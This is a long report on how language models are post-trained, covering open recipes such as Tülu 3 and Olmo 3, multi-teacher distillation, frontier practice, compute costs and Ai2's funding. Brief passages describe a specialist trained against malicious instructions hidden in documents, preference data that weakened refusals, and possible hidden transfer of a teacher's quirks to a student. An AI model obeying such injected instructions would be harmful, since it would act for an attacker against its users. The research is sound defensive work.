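Procedures transfer better than measurements. The order of Tülu 3's stages worked from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and Ai2 used it again for its own models, whereas the gain from each stage changed with size. The direction of an effect falls somewhere in between:

| Kind of finding | Evidence across sizes | Evidence across families |
|---|---|---|
| The order of post-training stages | Works from 8B to 405B | Works on Llama and Olmo |
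| Learning rates and reward data | Ai2 changed both at 405B | Little direct evidence |
| The course of a long mathematics run | Predictable within one model, not from one size to another | Two Llama-type models at most |
| The effect of a given reward on mathematics | Weaker or slower in some small models | Differs sharply between Qwen, Llama and OLMo |
| Preference training weakens refusals | Appears from 7B to 405B, but hardly at all at 405B | Appears in Llama and Olmo |
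| Methods against well-known failures | Hold in models up to 4.7 times larger | Mixed for trait training; otherwise little evidence |
| Methods for changing political stances | Bhatia and colleagues tested 3B to 8B | Llama and Qwen |
| Training a character from a constitution | Maiya and colleagues tested 4B to 8B | Llama, Qwen and Gemma |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about who should set defaults, but they have the least evidence from large models. The final SFT and DPO runs for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 would cost less than $10,000, so a university could repeat Bhatia and colleagues' experiment with reversed political preferences at that size. Before training begins, it could publish a forecast based on the 8-billion-parameter model.

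## How frontier post-training differs from the open recipes

Outsiders learn little about frontier models from a method, even one that works at every size, if developers now train those models differently. In a June 2026 review for Interconnects, Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, compared the main recipes published since 2022. Lambert thinks the open and frontier recipes diverged after Tülu 3. The comparison covers only developers that describe their training, and the most detailed accounts from 2026 come from Chinese companies and NVIDIA, which release their models' weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the recipes for Claude, Gemini and GPT resemble the published ones.

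### From one sequence to many specialists

OpenAI described the first widely copied recipe, the one for InstructGPT, in March 2022. People wrote example answers for SFT and compared the model's own answers, and a reward model learned to predict their comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to score well with the reward model. Meta kept this general approach for Llama 2 in 2023 but trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For Llama 3, it ran six rounds of sampling answers, selecting the best, and training the model with SFT and DPO. Ai2 wanted Tülu 3 to get better results than Llama 3 with a simpler process.

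| Model | Developer and date | Main steps after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI, March 2022 | SFT on human answers; reward model; reinforcement learning |
| Llama 3 | Meta, July 2024 | Six rounds of selecting answers, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | Ai2, November 2024 | SFT; DPO; RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Short SFT; reinforcement learning on reasoning; SFT on the model's best answers; more reinforcement learning |
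| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi, January 2026 | SFT; about six specialist models; distillation into one model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, April 2026 | More than ten specialists; distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA, June 2026 | SFT; reinforcement learning on all tasks; more than ten specialists; two rounds of distillation |

DeepSeek-V3, released a month after Tülu 3, went through SFT and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Lambert calls the two recipes remarkably similar, and Timbers thinks the main difference was computing power. So in late 2024, someone could learn from an open recipe much of what at least one strong developer was doing.

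That changed within weeks, when DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning the main source of improvement in R1. By the end of 2025, it had trained six specialists for V3.2, used their answers as SFT data for a single model, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company replaced that last stage entirely with distillation from specialists for its next model.

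As far as the public record shows, the leading recipes have largely dropped both human-written answers and DPO. Lambert guessed that NVIDIA, which had used DPO on smaller models, would have dropped it for its largest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes post-training with no DPO stage, which supports the guess.

Developers turned to specialist models because training one model on everything at once had become difficult. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse. As NVIDIA added more kinds of task, each training batch contained fewer examples of each kind, so the model learned each one less well. Companies large enough to have separate teams can also build specialists in parallel.

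Not every strong developer has made this change. Microsoft combined three specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on their answers, and the published recipes for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 don't include the 2026 form of distillation. Lambert cautions that the recipes may be more alike than their published descriptions suggest, because each company chooses what to describe.

### How several teachers train one student

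The new method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). "On-policy" means that the student model learns from answers it wrote itself. In outline:

1. Give the base model general SFT.
2. Train several specialists from the result, each on one domain such as mathematics, web search or safety, mostly by reinforcement learning.
3. Give the student a prompt from one domain and let it write an answer.
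4. Have that domain's specialist read the answer and calculate, at each point, how probable it would have made the token that the student wrote.
5. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move towards the specialist's, and repeat with prompts from all the domains.

The quantity that training reduces is the reverse KL divergence:

D = Σ S(v) × log( S(v) / T(v) )

S(v) is the student's probability for a possible next token v, T(v) is the specialist teacher's probability for the same token, and the sum covers every possible token. "Reverse" means the student's probabilities, rather than the teacher's, weight the average.

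Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and only two next tokens are possible. One begins an answer and the other begins a refusal. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

D = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 ≈ 0.31

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero when the two models agree.

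Xiaomi and NVIDIA estimate the divergence from the token the student wrote. The reward for that token is log T − log S, where T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and student gave it. The reward is about 0.41 if the student began to answer and −1.39 if it began to refuse. Weighted by how often each happens, the rewards average −0.31. This average is the negative of the divergence, so raising it lowers the divergence.

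SFT on a specialist's answers would show the student good answers but wouldn't correct the mistakes the student itself tends to make. RLVR trains on the student's own answers but gives each whole answer a single score. MOPD scores every token in the student's answer, without needing a program to check whether the answer is right. It can therefore teach tone or refusals as readily as mathematics, provided someone has first trained a specialist with the desired behaviour.

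Published reports disagree about how much of the vocabulary to use when comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities. DeepSeek uses all of it, over 100,000 tokens, because it considers estimates from single tokens noisy and unstable. NVIDIA tried using the full vocabulary or only the most likely tokens, saw no improvement, and got consistently worse results on some computer-use tests. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on the method used for MiMo-V2-Flash, found that scoring single tokens worked about as well as comparing the most likely tokens when the teachers and student had the same origin. Someone who had read all three reports would still have to test the options on their own model.

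A specialist can only correct what the student writes, and NVIDIA's results show how much this matters:

| Test | Student before | Student after two rounds | Specialist | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (GDPval) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Avoiding invented answers (OmniScience) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| Expert-level questions (HLE, without tools) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

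The specialist for expert-level questions had trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the student had never seen that reasoning. NVIDIA thinks the student seldom wrote reasoning like that, so the specialist had little to reinforce. By contrast, the student already declined some questions it couldn't answer, and it learned to decline them much more often. Values may transfer just as unevenly. A student that sometimes presents the other side of an argument could learn to do it regularly, but MOPD alone would probably not teach a student to raise an objection it never raises.

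### Teachers that do not combine

NVIDIA reports that teachers from substantially different training pipelines combine badly. Its teams had developed the student and many of the specialist teachers in parallel, with different SFT data. NVIDIA's explanation is that each model had learned its own way of reasoning, so the student's answers differed from what the specialists would write, and the specialists' probabilities became a poor signal for training the student.

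The remedy was a warm-up, a very light round of SFT on the specialists' data before distillation. On GDPval, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with the warm-up but only to 35.3 without it. On BrowseComp, it rose from 31.0 to 44.4 with it and to 33.0 without. The warm-up barely affected scores on the expert-level questions, which ended at 26.7 and 26.3.

*MOPD* independently supports this with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which training was smooth with specialists made from the same starting model but became unstable with an outside teacher. One outside-teacher run, which compared the most likely tokens, collapsed at around step 18. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA made the specialists for a later model from the same checkpoint as the student.

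A public body therefore can't expect to download another institution's specialist in, say, medical ethics and add it to its own recipe. It would probably have to train the specialist from its own student, or at least obtain the specialist's SFT data for a warm-up, which open weights don't include.

Teachers and students that share an origin also meet a condition that the subliminal-learning experiments identified as necessary for hidden transfer. A mathematics specialist with an odd political preference might pass it on to the student while correcting algebra. This is only a possibility, because the student in those experiments trained on the teacher's text and the effect was fragile. A lab could test it by giving one specialist a harmless quirk and checking whether the student picks it up.

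In the second of two distillation stages, NVIDIA also limited how strongly a specialist could penalize a token, by replacing the specialist's probabilities with a mixture of 20 percent specialist and 80 percent frozen student. In the example about medicines, the target probability of refusing becomes 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34, and the penalty for beginning a refusal shrinks from −1.39 to about −0.16. This made training more stable. It would also weaken a safety specialist's penalty on a dangerous answer, though the limit applies to every specialist.

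### Where values enter the new recipes

Safety is one of Xiaomi's specialist domains. A model judge scores answers for helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics (written marking criteria) and reference answers. DeepSeek also uses rubrics for tasks that a program can't check, but the model in training judges its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports needing only a small set of human annotations. It doesn't mention a specialist in safety or values in its description of the post-training pipeline.

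NVIDIA's report has more detail, and values enter at several points:

- The pretraining data includes multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, with reasoning written by one of Alibaba's Qwen models.
- The SFT data has about 135,000 safety examples. NVIDIA matched each prompt to a policy on how to respond, generated answers that followed the policy, and translated part of the English set into six other languages.
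- One specialist learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents such as medical notes or CVs. A program checks whether the model took the action the attacker wanted.
- The specialist in factual accuracy earned rewards for declining to answer when it was uncertain. NVIDIA adjusted the reward during training to balance accuracy against invented answers.
- A judge model trained the chat specialist by comparing pairs of answers, and can apply whatever principles its user writes.

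The last of these is the most useful to a public institution. NVIDIA has released the judge, so an institution could write its own principles and have the judge rank answers by them, much as the Swiss team used a Qwen model to apply its Charter. In its account of the chat specialist, NVIDIA explains how the judge handles principles but doesn't list the ones it used.

NVIDIA also depends on other companies' judgements. It used GLM-5, a model from a Chinese developer, to generate the candidate answers for its SFT chat data. This borrowing evidently isn't limited to nonprofits that can't afford an alternative.

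Developers also have to decide which specialist supervises which prompt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that they must choose the relevant teacher, its weight, and how to handle conflicts between domains. If a user asks about stopping an antidepressant, a chat specialist might discuss the options, while a safety specialist might urge them to see a doctor. Whoever assigns that prompt to a domain is choosing between those answers, even though the code appears only to sort data by subject.

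The reports contain little evidence about how distillation affects a model's values. NVIDIA's table comparing the student with its specialists covers eleven tests, and Xiaomi's covers twelve, but none of these tests measures refusals of harmful requests. A reader can learn that a safety specialist existed, but not how much of its behaviour reached the finished model.

Some of what outsiders have learned from open recipes will need revising for models trained this way. If a rule required developers to search for harmful preference pairs, like those Goodfire found in OLMo 2's data, developers who don't use DPO might have no pairs to search. An auditor would need to examine the rubrics, the judge's principles, the specialists and the rule that assigns prompts to them. Findings about SFT data should carry over better, since the 2026 recipes still begin with SFT.

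### How far the open recipes have fallen behind

Lambert told Timbers that Tülu 3 was simpler than the frontier laboratories' recipes but probably produced similar results. He considers Olmo 3 "not representative of what all the frontier labs are doing". Ai2 added reasoning to its existing recipe rather than rebuilding it around reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did. He thinks Ai2's approach was easier but left less room for improvement. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects when he left the institute, he describes fully open post-training recipes as "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind.

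Lambert led much of this work and had no obvious reason to belittle it, so his judgement deserves weight. He does have an interest in support for open research, which he says he wants to continue, and a growing gap is an argument for that support. He also isn't sure that a recipe built mainly on reinforcement learning, like DeepSeek's, would help models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, roughly the sizes of Olmo 3. The older recipe may therefore be good enough for a city or hospital that wants a model of that size.

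It's also unclear how much of the new complexity is necessary. Timbers suspects that some changes follow fashion more than careful ablations. He points out that NVIDIA got large gains in an earlier model from reinforcement learning on human preferences, which other developers had largely abandoned. He also doesn't know how much better MOPD is than training on the specialists' answers. According to Timbers, the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 teams both changed the randomness of the model's answers during reinforcement learning, but one recommends starting high and the other starting low.

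The published reports make it easier for outsiders to catch up. Lambert finds Chinese laboratories especially willing to share fine technical detail, and Timbers considers MOPD a fairly simple change to existing reinforcement learning code. By November 2026, the method had spread beyond the companies that introduced it. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes how developers used it to combine four specialist models into one for semiconductor engineering.

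NVIDIA went further and released training data, reinforcement learning environments and recipes along with the weights. Lambert would like it to release the specialists too. With the specialists and the student from before distillation, researchers could study the merging stage without paying for the earlier training. They could, for instance, give the safety specialist twice the weight and measure the effect on refusals and on medical questions, which they can't learn from a written description alone.

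### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about values

The companies with the most widely used closed models publish long statements of the values they want, but much less about how they train models to have those values. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude does outline the training. The company trains the model on documents about Claude, trains it to imitate an AI that behaves well, and uses reinforcement learning to strengthen the character it wants. It also uses the constitution to generate and grade training data. Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI describes one procedure in detail, but for a much older model.

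Outsiders understand all of these steps in general terms. Tice and colleagues trained models on stories of well-behaved AI, Maiya and colleagues trained characters from short constitutions, and the Swiss team rewarded answers that fitted its Charter. But outsiders don't know how many documents Anthropic uses, what its graders reward when two principles conflict, or what happened when it changed a passage and trained again.

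OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls it a "public description of how we want our models to behave" and organises it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries.

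OpenAI has published some of its methods. In 2024 it described deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of safety policies and practises reasoning from them before it answers. A judge model that can see the policies scores the results. OpenAI has also described the trait training that Samyani and Jozdien later rebuilt from open parts. These publications explain how training towards a written standard can work, but they don't give a recipe for training a model to follow the current Spec.

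OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. This counts against a strong version of the Know-how premise, because a frontier developer can write down the defaults it wants before it knows how to train them in fully. A public body could do the same.

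OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) links the Spec to the company's hope that more people will be able to understand AI and help shape it. The Spec lets people argue with OpenAI's aims, but to check whether a disappointing answer reflects those aims or a failure of training, they would need something closer to the examples, rewards and intermediate checkpoints that Ai2 publishes.

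### Why the open-weight gap is a different gap

People usually measure how far open models are behind closed ones by comparing test scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

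Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In Raschka's figures, the gap fluctuates. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be larger.

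These figures measure what finished models can do, which is a poor guide to what outsiders know about making them. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model about three months behind the best closed one, but learns only what Moonshot chooses to describe about its training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Moonshot could close the remaining gap in scores without outsiders learning anything new about how to shape a model's values.

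Conversely, a university could publish a complete, up-to-date recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model that scores far below Kimi. The recipe would not narrow the open-weight gap, but regulators could learn a good deal from it about how distillation from specialist models affects refusals.

The recipe gap can be roughly estimated for one method, MOPD. Xiaomi published its account of the method in January 2026, and NVIDIA released a recipe that used it, with much of the data, in June. Outsiders therefore waited about five months for an open recipe, and longer if closed developers had been using MOPD privately before January. In June, Timbers was still discussing with colleagues at Ai2 how to implement it. Even a rough estimate isn't possible for value-shaping, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published a complete recipe to compare with the open ones.

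## Skills, compute and institutions that a written recipe does not supply

If people who have built open recipes are right, outsiders would still have a lot to learn even with a complete recipe for Claude or GPT. In his June 2026 conversation with Timbers on Interconnects, Lambert said that companies and nonprofits both ask him for advice on post-training, but that he doesn't know how to give it without spending "twenty hours a week" on the details of a particular recipe. He added that even a fully detailed recipe is "still hard to modify and study". On this view, developers would keep part of their advantage after publishing everything, and a weaker version of the Know-how premise would still hold.

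### What practitioners say is missing

Much of what Lambert describes is coordination. He says that running a complicated post-training project means "wrangling an org chart", because many people's data and experiments have to end up in one model. Ai2 couldn't add teams as Meta could, so it settled on three clear stages for Tülu 3. Its organisation had hardly changed by the time of Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks this is a large part of why the recipe hardly changed either. The order of stages in Olmo 3 therefore partly reflects the staffing of an institute with about 200 employees, but technical reports rarely mention such constraints, so a reader could take the order entirely as a finding about the best way to train a model.

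In his farewell post on Interconnects, Lambert recalls that he sent 40 percent more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 while finishing Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and that this won him an award called "The Cat Herder".

A working recipe is easier to reuse than to rebuild. Ai2 released OLMo 2 about a month after Tülu 3, and Lambert says of its post-training, "We just applied the recipe." Adding reasoning took much longer. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, but it came out about ten months after DeepSeek-R1. Timbers says he has often seen recipes collapse because a team changed too many things at once.

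Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is underdeveloped, so they had to search for good settings for each base model by experiment. For SFT on the 32-billion-parameter model, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. Because of unstable hardware, DPO stretched over several days and the reinforcement learning stage lost at least one day out of about five. An institution that applies the published settings to a different base model will probably have to repeat some of this search.

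A podcast host asked Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek. Patel answered, "It's not money, it's talent, man" (quoted in Lambert, *Open-source AI without Jensen*, 2026). He pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and the developer of Grok have all fallen behind Chinese laboratories at times while spending more. But he also thinks Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as those of the American laboratories and mainly lack computing power. If so, the skill isn't confined to the companies that set most people's defaults. Patel was also talking about building one of the world's best models, which is much harder than changing what an existing model refuses.

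All three have a stake in the question. Lambert was preparing a book and a course on post-training, and such advice is worth more if recipes are hard to use. He and Timbers were leaving Ai2, and it is more comfortable to blame a late model on the organisation's small size than on having chosen the wrong approach. Patel's firm sells analysis of the AI industry to people who want to know which companies are ahead. Their testimony is still valuable, because few people outside the large companies have done this work, but it needs checking against what outsiders have achieved.

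### What outsiders have managed

Xiao and Aranguri traced and repaired the weakened refusals in OLMo 2, a model they had not built. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Lambert's remark. The likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Xiao and Aranguri altered one stage to change one behaviour, and used a test to check whether it had worked. People who ask Lambert for advice presumably want a better model overall, which requires every stage to work well with the others. Building a whole assistant around a new set of values, as the Swiss team did with about a hundred contributors, is closer to that kind of work, while changing a refusal policy is closer to what Xiao and Aranguri did.

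Lambert's career suggests that people can acquire the skill fairly quickly in the right place. He trained as an electrical engineer, wrote a doctorate that drew on reinforcement learning, and says he learned about language models in 2023. He joined Ai2 that October and was assembling the team for Tülu 3 by the following summer. He was not a beginner, but he had not come from a frontier developer, and he learned much of the work at a nonprofit.

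He also reports visiting "a top ML university" and hearing many graduate students say they were building on Olmo. He gives no count, and students who come to talk to a visitor from Ai2 are not a representative sample. In March 2026 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported Ai2's figure of more than 33 million downloads. That figure is no more informative, because it covers over 300 models and other releases and does not separate people who download a model to summarise emails from people who retrain it.

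Published research is better evidence. Several research groups, including Goodfire and the MATS team, have used Ai2's data or checkpoints to study values or closely related behaviour. Ai2 points to other outside studies, including one on gaps in Olmo's medical knowledge and one on its reuse of human-written text. The recipes also help with questions that have little to do with values. For example, *LinMix* (2026) trained thousands of tiny models of OLMo 2's design to work out how to mix pretraining data. These examples show that researchers elsewhere can experiment with the recipes, but not how many of them could produce an assistant that a government would want to offer to the public.

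### What Olmo 3 cost

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors at $2 per processor-hour. About 47 of those days went to pretraining and related stages and 9 to post-training. The figure mostly covers applying a recipe that Ai2 had already worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

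Working it out cost far more. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing behind the whole Olmo 3 family, including failed runs and ablations:

| Stage | All processor-hours | Final runs only | Share spent on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
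| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% |

At $2 an hour, the total comes to about $16.7 million. This excludes another 4.9 million hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer that Ai2 used to generate synthetic training data. Frontier has a different type of processor, so the two sets of hours can't simply be added together.

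Post-training accounts for 21 percent of the hours in the table. That is still the smaller share, but Wolfe's figure of more than 90 percent for pretraining understated it.

Ai2 spent more than 33 hours on alternatives it didn't use for every hour of DPO in a final run. Much of the skill that Lambert describes consists of knowing how those experiments turned out. Frontier developers work in a similar way. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three major AI companies. A published recipe spares outsiders part of the search, but it helps less the more their base model and aims differ from Ai2's.

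### The price of changing only the last stages

Two dollars an hour is now too low a price for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 customers were paying an average of $2.74 an hour, according to one index of transactions, and that the median advertised price was $3.53. Money did not always guarantee access, either. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, by which time providers had no capacity left to rent on demand, a shortage that talent alone could not have solved.

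Suppose a university wants the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct to answer questions about illegal drugs more openly. Ai2 trained Instruct from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT on reasoning examples, and the university can start from the same point with its own refusals and preference pairs. Morrison and colleagues report the hours for each remaining stage:

- SFT on direct answers: 647
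- DPO: 775
- Reinforcement learning: 5,706, split equally between generating answers and updating the model

The sum is 7,128 processor-hours. At $2.74 an hour, the university would pay about $19,500, or $25,200 at the median advertised price. Other parts of the Olmo 3 recipe compare as follows:

| Work | Processor-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for the 7B Instruct model | 225 | $600 |
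| All Instruct stages, 7B | 4,169 | $11,400 |
| All Instruct stages, 32B | 7,128 | $19,500 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model | 96,561 | $265,000 |
| The 32B base model and its SFT on reasoning | 1,120,912 | $3.1 million |
| The whole Olmo 3 family, with experiments | 8,335,040 | $22.8 million |

Changing the last stages of the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model therefore costs less than 1 percent of what repeating the earlier stages would. The university would probably need more than one attempt, though. Ai2's post-training experiments used about twelve times as many hours as its final post-training runs, and at that ratio the project would need roughly 92,000 hours and $250,000.

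It could reduce that by experimenting on the 7-billion-parameter model, where SFT and DPO together take 392 hours. Eighteen such trials would take about as much compute as one complete run on the larger model. However, some effects on refusals may change with model size, as they did when Ai2 scaled up Tülu 3.

Reasoning models are much more expensive to alter. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 Think's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the processors that updated the model sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for those answers to be generated. A public body could save over 90 percent of the cost after SFT by choosing an assistant that answers directly, but it would give up reasoning, the ability that most improves performance on hard problems.

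#### Who can afford it

A university that owns its hardware can do the smaller training jobs without renting compute. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of academic computing, priced a machine with eight H100s at $250,000. Running continuously, that machine would need about two days for SFT and DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and three weeks for all the Instruct stages. Producing the 32-billion-parameter base model would take it 16 years. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that pretraining a smaller research model, with 4 billion parameters, on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000.

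The Swiss national supercomputer that trained Apertus has over 10,000 processors. If these were as fast as Ai2's, the entire Olmo 3 project, including failures, would have used about a tenth of the machine's capacity for a year. Grants have also paid for large open models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a €3 million grant for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model whose final training run used 37 percent of the project's energy.

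None of these figures includes salaries, which make up most of the cost at the scale of a university project. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, Ai2's advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher, offers $159,650 a year, eight times the cost of the Instruct stages of the 32-billion-parameter model. Patel's point holds here in a modest form, since a university can find $20,000 for processors more easily than it can hire and keep someone who knows how to use them.

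Renting a training service may reduce the need for engineers. Timbers thinks academic users would do better with a service like Tinker than with reserving their own cluster. With Tinker, the customer supplies the data and training method, and a company runs the hardware. But the customer then depends on the company to keep the service running. Timbers believed OpenAI had begun closing its fine-tuning service, though he wasn't certain.

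### Departures and money at Ai2

An institution that plans to build on Ai2's recipes also needs to know whether Ai2 will release new ones. On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on large-scale AI at the frontier, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether keeping pace with companies that spend billions was the best use of donated money. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive.

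Within weeks, Microsoft had hired Farhadi for its Superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the Olmo project; Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's image-and-text models; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer. Lambert and Timbers had left by the end of June. Lambert writes that he wanted a fresh start and never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3.

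Money was probably part of the reason. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. Unnamed people told GeekWire that the fund is replacing its annual support for the whole institute with grants for particular proposals, and that they expect it to favour practical applications over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its own strategy. Hilf said that every programme planned for 2026 was funded, which leaves funding for 2027 uncertain.

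Later grants fit the unnamed sources' account. The fund is supporting an accelerator for AI in biological design, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop a climate model (Bishop, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, 2026). Both projects are meant to produce open tools, but people would not learn from either how to shape an assistant's values.

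The largest known commitment to open language models at Ai2 is a five-year, $152 million initiative, backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for scientific research. It averages about $30 million a year, more than the $22.8 million that all of Olmo 3's training would cost at current prices, but it also has to pay for people. Ai2 said in March that the departures would not affect the initiative, even though Hajishirzi was one of its principal investigators.

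In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Lambert calls this a major setback for open models in the United States. Huang had championed them personally, and Lambert expects much of Nvidia's funding for them to disappear while the company concentrates on stability. He doesn't report any change to the Ai2 grant, and he notes that Nvidia still has a commercial motive to support open models, because if a few large AI companies dominate, they may design their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's. He also worries that politicians will restrict open models without Huang to defend them. These are one advocate's predictions, made within days of the resignation, and they concern open models in general more than published recipes.

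### What Ai2 has released since

Ai2 has continued to release work since the departures. In October 2026 it published Olmo-core 3, software for training large models in which only part of the network is active for each token. It released Olmicro on 30 November and DR Tulu 2 a day later.

DR Tulu 2, the most relevant example for post-training, is a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions by searching and reading many documents. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that training such an agent with reinforcement learning can take about 10 million searches, and that fees for searching the live web had come to around $5,000 per run. The team instead collected documents in advance and had the agent search those. In its comparison, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average wait for results fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. The agent still worked on the live web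 after training, and it beat the strongest earlier open agent by an average of 9.7 points across ten benchmarks.

Ai2 released the weights, code and training environments, and trained the agent without distilling another model. This should encourage public bodies that worry about inheriting another model's judgements, although the training covered research skills and not contested values. Ai2 also found that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new kind of research task, and a small team could write that many by hand.

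Still, none of these three releases is a new recipe for a general assistant. Of the nine news items Ai2 posted between August and November, six concerned robotics, climate, satellite data, medicine or scientific work. The institute continues to publish, but projects like Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have become a smaller part of its work.

### Other suppliers

Other organisations could take over some of the work. Marin, a project based at Stanford, has published fully open base models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In Ai2's own tests, Marin's larger model roughly matched Olmo 3's on general knowledge questions but scored 49.3 in mathematics, against 61.9 for Olmo 3's. Timbers singles out Marin for praise and argues that such projects do good science partly because they can't afford to buy large amounts of data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released the data mixtures and training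 settings for its 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 in 2025, and later published a long guide to the decisions behind it, which records some of the practical judgement that a bare recipe omits.

Fewer suppliers offer complete post-training. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think with only three other fully open assistants: their own OLMo 2, Apertus and K2-V2. K2-V2 came closest, scoring 78.4 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition against Olmo's 80.6, while Apertus, which had no reinforcement learning at the time, solved almost none of the problems. Nvidia has published more about current methods than any of these suppliers, through its Nemotron models, but its plans are now the least certain.

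These projects are less independent of one another than they appear from the list. Apertus took much of its post-training data from Ai2, so the Apertus teams in Zurich and Lausanne would also be affected if Ai2 stopped publishing for a long time. But nobody can withdraw what is already public. If Ai2 closed tomorrow, a university could still repeat Tülu 3's ablations in 2030, though the data would become less and less useful for learning how companies train their models.

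### Where the skill goes

The departures can be read as a sign that open projects train researchers for industry for free. Donors and taxpayers pay for researchers to learn how to build large models, and a company then hires the best of them. Lambert sees a wider problem, that people who wanted to become professors feel they have to take industry money instead. The Microsoft hires fit the free-training reading well, since the company recruited people who had led the work and could coordinate it, a skill Lambert says recipes don't contain.

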